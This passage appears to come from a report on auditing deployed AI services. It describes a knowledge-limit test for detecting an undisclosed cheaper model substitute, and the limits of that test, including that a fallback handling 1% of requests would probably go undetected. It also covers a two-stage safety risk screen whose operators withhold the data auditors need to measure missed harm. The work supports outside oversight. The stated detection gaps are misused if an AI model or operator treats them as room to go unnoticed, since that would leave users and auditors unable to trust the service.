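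Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed switch of model. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. In simulations with stored answers, two rounds of questions detected a cheaper substitute 95% of the time once it handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Such a test would probably miss a fallback that handles 1% of requests.

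Operators' reports often omit information that outsiders need to evaluate a cascade. *SIRF* (2026) describes a two-stage risk screen that had run in a commercial service for months, but withholds traffic volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. Bhatti and Vaddina wanted to rescore a published evaluation of safety routing against a fairer baseline, but found none that included results for each request. They recommend publishing those results along with the held-out categories. To measure missed harm, an auditor would also need a random sample of the requests that the first stage cleared, which only the operator can supply.
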